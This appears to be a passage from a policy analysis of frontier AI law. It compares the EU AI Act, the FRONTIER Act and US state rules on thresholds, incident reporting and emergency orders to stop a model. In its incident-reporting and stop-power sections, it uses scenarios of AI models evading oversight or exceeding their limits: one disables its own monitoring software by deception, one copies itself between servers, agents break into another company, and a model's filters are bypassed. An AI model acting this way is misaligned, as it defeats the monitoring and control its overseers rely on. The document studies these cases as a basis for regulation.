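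Expiry dates are riskier. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of cyberattacks with the government or each other. Its long-term authority expired in September 2025, and it has since depended on short extensions in government funding bills, although a long renewal has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, refuses to let a long renewal through without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Because the law had an expiry date, one chairman could block its long-term renewal over a separate issue.

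The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. He also wants Congress to update the law for AI, for example by covering distillation attacks. More than a year of deadlines has produced no such update, although people who favour expiry dates say they force legislators to make them.

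The law also has powerful supporters. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries are lobbying to extend it to 2035 before the latest extension ends on 11 December. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would also have extended it, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A frontier duty about to expire would have no such support, because the companies it binds would benefit from letting it lapse.

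A review clause avoids this problem. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the act periodically and report to Parliament and the Council, and the duties continue regardless of the findings. A review can still lead to a rollback, but supporters are then defending a law that remains in force.

### Money and thresholds

An agency with no staff cannot enforce a strong law. Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by letting it draw its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking for money each year. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. A year later, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The administration's lawyers then argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw money while the Federal Reserve was running losses.

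The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, makes the largest platforms pay a yearly fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the Commission's fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court objected only to the procedure, and it left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error. Frontier developers could easily afford a supervision fee. The FRONTIER Act's fees, however, cover only the cost of keeping a register, leaving licences, inspections and emergency orders to the annual budget.

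Thresholds raise a different problem, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls "governance misspecification". A rule relies on a measurable stand-in for what lawmakers care about, and the stand-in stops matching it. LawAI's examples include the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated digital music recorders but left out recordings on computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court ruled that the law did not apply to them. LawAI recommends reviewing rules often, updating them quickly and stating their specific purpose in the text. A clear purpose would also help anyone who later had to judge whether an amendment resulted from regulatory capture.

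Compute thresholds are a stand-in of this kind. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 0.75 × 10^26 in two years, so a law that starts at 10^26 would no longer cover an equally dangerous model.

The July FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds every two years and consider advances in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. But officials could only raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, so every change they made would narrow the law. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that an agency could not extend the law to them. Separate thresholds for revenue and spending already protect most small companies from the heavier duties, though, so a power to lower the compute threshold would mainly add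 light reporting duties for them.

The AI Act lets the Commission move its threshold in either direction, which creates a risk that the Commission could raise it under pressure. The safest design would let officials lower a threshold by an ordinary rule but raise it only after publishing evidence that the models the law would no longer cover are not dangerous.

### Four tests for a route

These devices help only if the duty is in a suitable law. Four tests cover most of the problems in the cases so far.

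- Reach: does the trigger occur before the danger, and does it cover models that the developer uses only internally?
- Exposure: what protection could lawmakers lose when they open the host law or pass the new one?
- Durability: would the duty survive a court challenge and a government that dislikes it?
- Speed: when could the duty first apply?

The tests often conflict. The June order to Anthropic was very fast and not at all durable, while a new federal statute would last longer but might not apply for years.

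The EU's AI Act already covers most of the duties, so the table mainly shows what the act lacks. "Medium" exposure means that the Commission's review of its digital laws could lead to a proposal to reopen the act, though the 2026 amendment did not change these duties.

| Duty in the EU | Best route | Reach | Exposure | Durability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Act, with details in the Code of Practice | Released models; internal use disputed | Medium | Duty to limit risks is firm, Code is voluntary | In force |
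| Risk assessment | AI Act | Covers risks from development, but internal-only models disputed | Medium | Firm | In force |
| Incident reporting | AI Act, with a wider definition if it reopens | Often only after harm | Medium | Firm but narrow | In force; wider definition a year or more after a proposal |
| Outside audit | Code now, AI Act if it reopens | Mostly released models | High, since changing the Code needs no vote | Weak | Now, for companies that signed |
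| Security of model weights | AI Act | Released models; internal use disputed | Medium | Firm, though "adequate" is vague | In force |
| Whistleblower protection | Whistleblower Directive of 2019 | Breaches of the act, not every danger | Low | Firm, with national laws behind it | Since August 2026 |
| Obeying an order to stop | AI Act | Models on the market | Medium | Firm, with review by EU courts | Since August 2026 |

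Whistleblower protection is the clearest success for an older law. A single sentence in the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and the directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The directive also bars governments from using it as a reason to reduce existing protection. But it protects people who report breaches, so an engineer who reports a frightening but lawful experiment may not be covered.

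The act is weakest on outside audits. No article requires a developer to hire an auditor, though the Commission can partly make up for this by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model. The gap is a reason to amend the act some day, but probably not enough reason to reopen it.

US states have acted before Congress, so the table shows what a federal law could add and, under "exposure", the existing protection it might displace. The federal dates depend on Congress passing a bill in 2027. That is optimistic, because Saxena reported that the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 were all still waiting to reach the House floor in mid-September.

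| Duty in the US | Best route | Reach | Exposure | Durability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Stand-alone law | Good, if training is the trigger | State frameworks | Free speech claims | California now, New York and Illinois in January 2027, federal 2028 |
| Risk assessment | Stand-alone law | Good, including internal use | State disclosure rules | Better if reports are confidential | As above |
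| Incident reporting | Mixed law | Good | State reporting rules | Good | States as above, federal from late 2027 |
| Outside audit | Stand-alone law | Good | Illinois's audit | Depends on an agency licensing verifiers | Illinois 2028, federal later |
| Security of model weights | Mixed law: new duty to guard them, export law for foreign access | Good | Low | Good | Export law now, new duty 2028 |
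| Whistleblower protection | Mixed law: new protection, old procedure | Good, if it covers lawful dangers | Low, if it is a floor | Good | Within months of passage |
| Obeying an order to stop | Stand-alone law, with export law as a backup | Good | Older federal powers | Needs early court review | On passage |

Whistleblower protection would be the easiest federal duty to add. The Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 statutes, so Congress would need to define whom the law protects and for which disclosures, but it would not need to create a new enforcer. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill along these lines in 2025. Whistleblower protection does not depend on thresholds or licensed verifiers, and it makes the other duties easier to enforce, because staff are often the only people who know that a company has hidden an incident.

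### Incident reporting, worked through

Suppose engineers discover that a model they use only inside the company has switched off part of the software that monitors it. Nobody has been hurt, and nothing has left the company's servers. A regulator would want to hear about it within days, because other developers may have models that can do the same.

The obvious American law to amend is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires operators of essential services, such as power companies, to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. The agency has experience with confidential reports, but the law puts the duty to report on the victim of an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the law could at most have required a report from Hugging Face. To cover the disabled monitoring software,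 Congress would have to add a new regulated party and a new definition of an incident.

The 2022 act also has no default that applies if the agency's rule is late. Its reporting duty starts only when the final rule takes effect, and the agency missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it. Daniel, who blames lower staffing and budgets, told Roll Call that the agency now sends fewer alerts as well.

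A stand-alone law can define the incident directly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American state bills with the EU AI Act, finds broad agreement on the outline of frontier rules but continuing disagreement on definitions and scope. The FRONTIER Act defines incidents well. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of its four kinds of critical incident require no harm, and the July bill cut the deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The disabled monitoring software would count as a critical incident if the model had used deception to disable it, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and had materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

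The bill is again weakest where it depends on an agency's timetable. Developers must report through a channel that the department has 180 days to set up, and the bill provides no substitute if the department is late. Until the channel opens, the country could have less reporting than it has today, because on the sponsors' reading California could no longer enforce its own rule. That rule requires a report within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

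A mixed law would fix this most easily. The new statute would specify the definition, the regulated party and the deadline, and developers would send reports through the cyber agency's existing system until the Commerce Department's was ready. The 2022 act already has a provision that spares companies duplicate reports when another federal agency receives substantially the same information. State rules would lapse only when federal reporting began. The drawbacks are a second agency with access to sensitive reports and a second set of congressional committees to satisfy.

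The mixed law is the best of the three options, but Congress should be less willing to trade away state powers over reporting than over any other duty. Three states already cover the main developers, and a company can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours, except that California allows only 24 hours in urgent cases. A federal law would mostly add coverage of weight thefts that have hurt nobody, and analysts with security clearances who can connect one company's incident with foreign intelligence. If Congress stays deadlocked, adding AI developers to the 2022 act through the yearly defence bill would be a reasonable second choice, provided the amendment leaves state rules alone. An incident that all three states' definitions missed would strengthen the case for a full federal law.

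The EU already requires developers to report serious incidents, but its definition mostly covers events that have caused harm. The Commission can issue guidance that reads the definition broadly, and the Code of Practice fills some of the gap for its signatories. A separate EU law on AI incidents would have to go through the full legislative process to improve one definition, and it would leave developers with two overlapping duties, so the main decision is whether to amend the AI Act.

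As a rough calculation, suppose that on the strictness scale from earlier, a better definition gains 5 points if the amendment goes well, and reopening the chapter on general-purpose models loses 20 points if it goes badly. Reopening is worthwhile only if the chance of it going badly is below 20%, the point at which the expected gain (80% of 5) equals the expected loss (20% of 20). With the present Parliament and Commission, few supporters of the act would put the chance that low. But if the Commission reopens the chapter for its own reasons, supporters face the risk anyway and should ask for the better definition. The case for reopening would also be stronger if a developer lawfully withheld a report of a serious escape, because the amendment would be more valuable and a rollback harder to defend in public.

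### The power to stop a model, worked through

This power has to work both when a model already on sale turns out to help users design a virus and when an unreleased model starts copying itself between its developer's servers. Congress could amend export law, create a stand-alone power like the FRONTIER Act's, or combine a new power with existing ones.

| | Amended export law | Stand-alone law | Mixed law |
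|---|---|---|---|
| Model on sale | Foreign users only | All users | All users |
| Internal model | Foreign staff only | Covered | Covered |
| Time to a first order | Days | Days, or at once if urgent | Days, or at once if urgent |
| Courts in the first weeks | Very narrow review | Constitutional claims only | Early review, if Congress provides it |
| If the new power fails | Not applicable | No other federal power | Export law remains |

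Amending export law would be the quickest of the three to enact, because the House has already passed a bill on remote access. It would settle whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model needs a licence. But it would not cover American users of the virus-designing model, and it would do almost nothing about the model copying itself.

The FRONTIER Act's power covers both emergencies and allows narrower orders than the one Anthropic received in June. The commerce secretary could restrict a model only for certain users or purposes, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. If the concern was a technique for bypassing Fable 5's filters, an order could have required a better filter and expired once Anthropic installed it. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) means roughly this when it asks for "a fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause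 a model.

The bill's main faults are that courts can hardly review the first 45 days, and that its exclusivity clause leaves no older powers to fall back on if the new one fails. A mixed law could keep the older powers but apply the new procedure to them. Any federal official who restricted a frontier model on safety grounds, under any statute, would then have to publish reasons, meet the same deadlines and face review in the same court. Companies would keep most of the certainty that the exclusivity clause gives them. For the first weeks, Congress could adopt the federal mining law's five-day limit for answering requests for temporary relief.

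Registration is another way to stop a model. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models before releasing them in a country, giving the government confidential information about training, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a worker may legally work. If the government suspended a registration, businesses across the country would have to stop using the model, even if its developer was foreign and ignored American orders.

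The FRONTIER Act also has a register, but it lists companies. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing, but the penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for companies of this size. Officials would have no power to suspend a filing because a model was dangerous, and buyers would have no duty to check anything. Adding that power and that duty would make emergency orders easier to enforce, except against a model that its developer uses only internally. Hadfield also notes that buyers would need a technical means of checking a model's status, perhaps every time their software calls it.

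The mixed law is therefore the best choice for the United States. The case for a new statute is stronger for this duty than for any other, because no state has this power and a federal one would displace nothing at state level. Two things could change that. If a court ruled that remote use is an export, the government would already have a workable power over foreign users, and the new law could concentrate on domestic and internal use. If the Commerce Department used its powers to punish companies the president disliked, Congress would have good reason to give the decision to an independent agency, even if that meant a longer wait.

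In the EU, the Commission's existing power to restrict or recall a model is enough to deal with one that designs viruses. To act against a model that copies itself, the Commission would have to rely on its power to demand measures against risk and on a broad reading of when a model reaches the market, and the developer could contest both. This legal uncertainty is a stronger reason to amend the AI Act than its definition of an incident, because a regulator can learn of incidents by other means but needs legal power to issue an order. It may still be wiser to wait until the Commission finishes its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could show how far the present text extends.

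### Different decisions for Brussels and Washington

The EU and Congress need different safeguards because the EU must decide whether to reopen its existing frontier law, while Congress must decide which existing protections its first one may displace.

Supporters of the AI Act have one procedural protection. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if lawmakers' amendments would distort it, provided it gives reasons. If the Commission proposed one new article on internal use and the Council used it to cut the other duties, the Commission could withdraw the whole proposal, leaving the present act in force. This helps only if the Commission wants to protect the act and no deadline makes it unacceptable to keep the present text. The Commission should therefore propose stronger frontier duties on their own, when no other part of the act is about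 to take effect, and publish an impact assessment with the proposal so that lawmakers can tell whether it corrects a flaw or makes a concession.

In Congress, the most important clause is the one that preempts state law, and an expiry date can be useful there because it hurts whoever needs the provision renewed. If the federal duties expire, the public has to ask for them back. If the preemption expires and the duties continue, companies have to ask for its renewal, and supporters of regulation can demand something in return. That is a reason to restore the end date that the July bill dropped from its preemption clause.

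Congress has set such an end date before. In 1996 it barred the states from adding rules on several aspects of credit reporting until the start of 2004. Lenders wanted to keep the ban, and in December 2003 Congress made it permanent in a law that also gave everyone a free credit report each year and new protection against identity theft. The end date gave consumers leverage to win these protections, but only once, and the states have not regained their power over those subjects.
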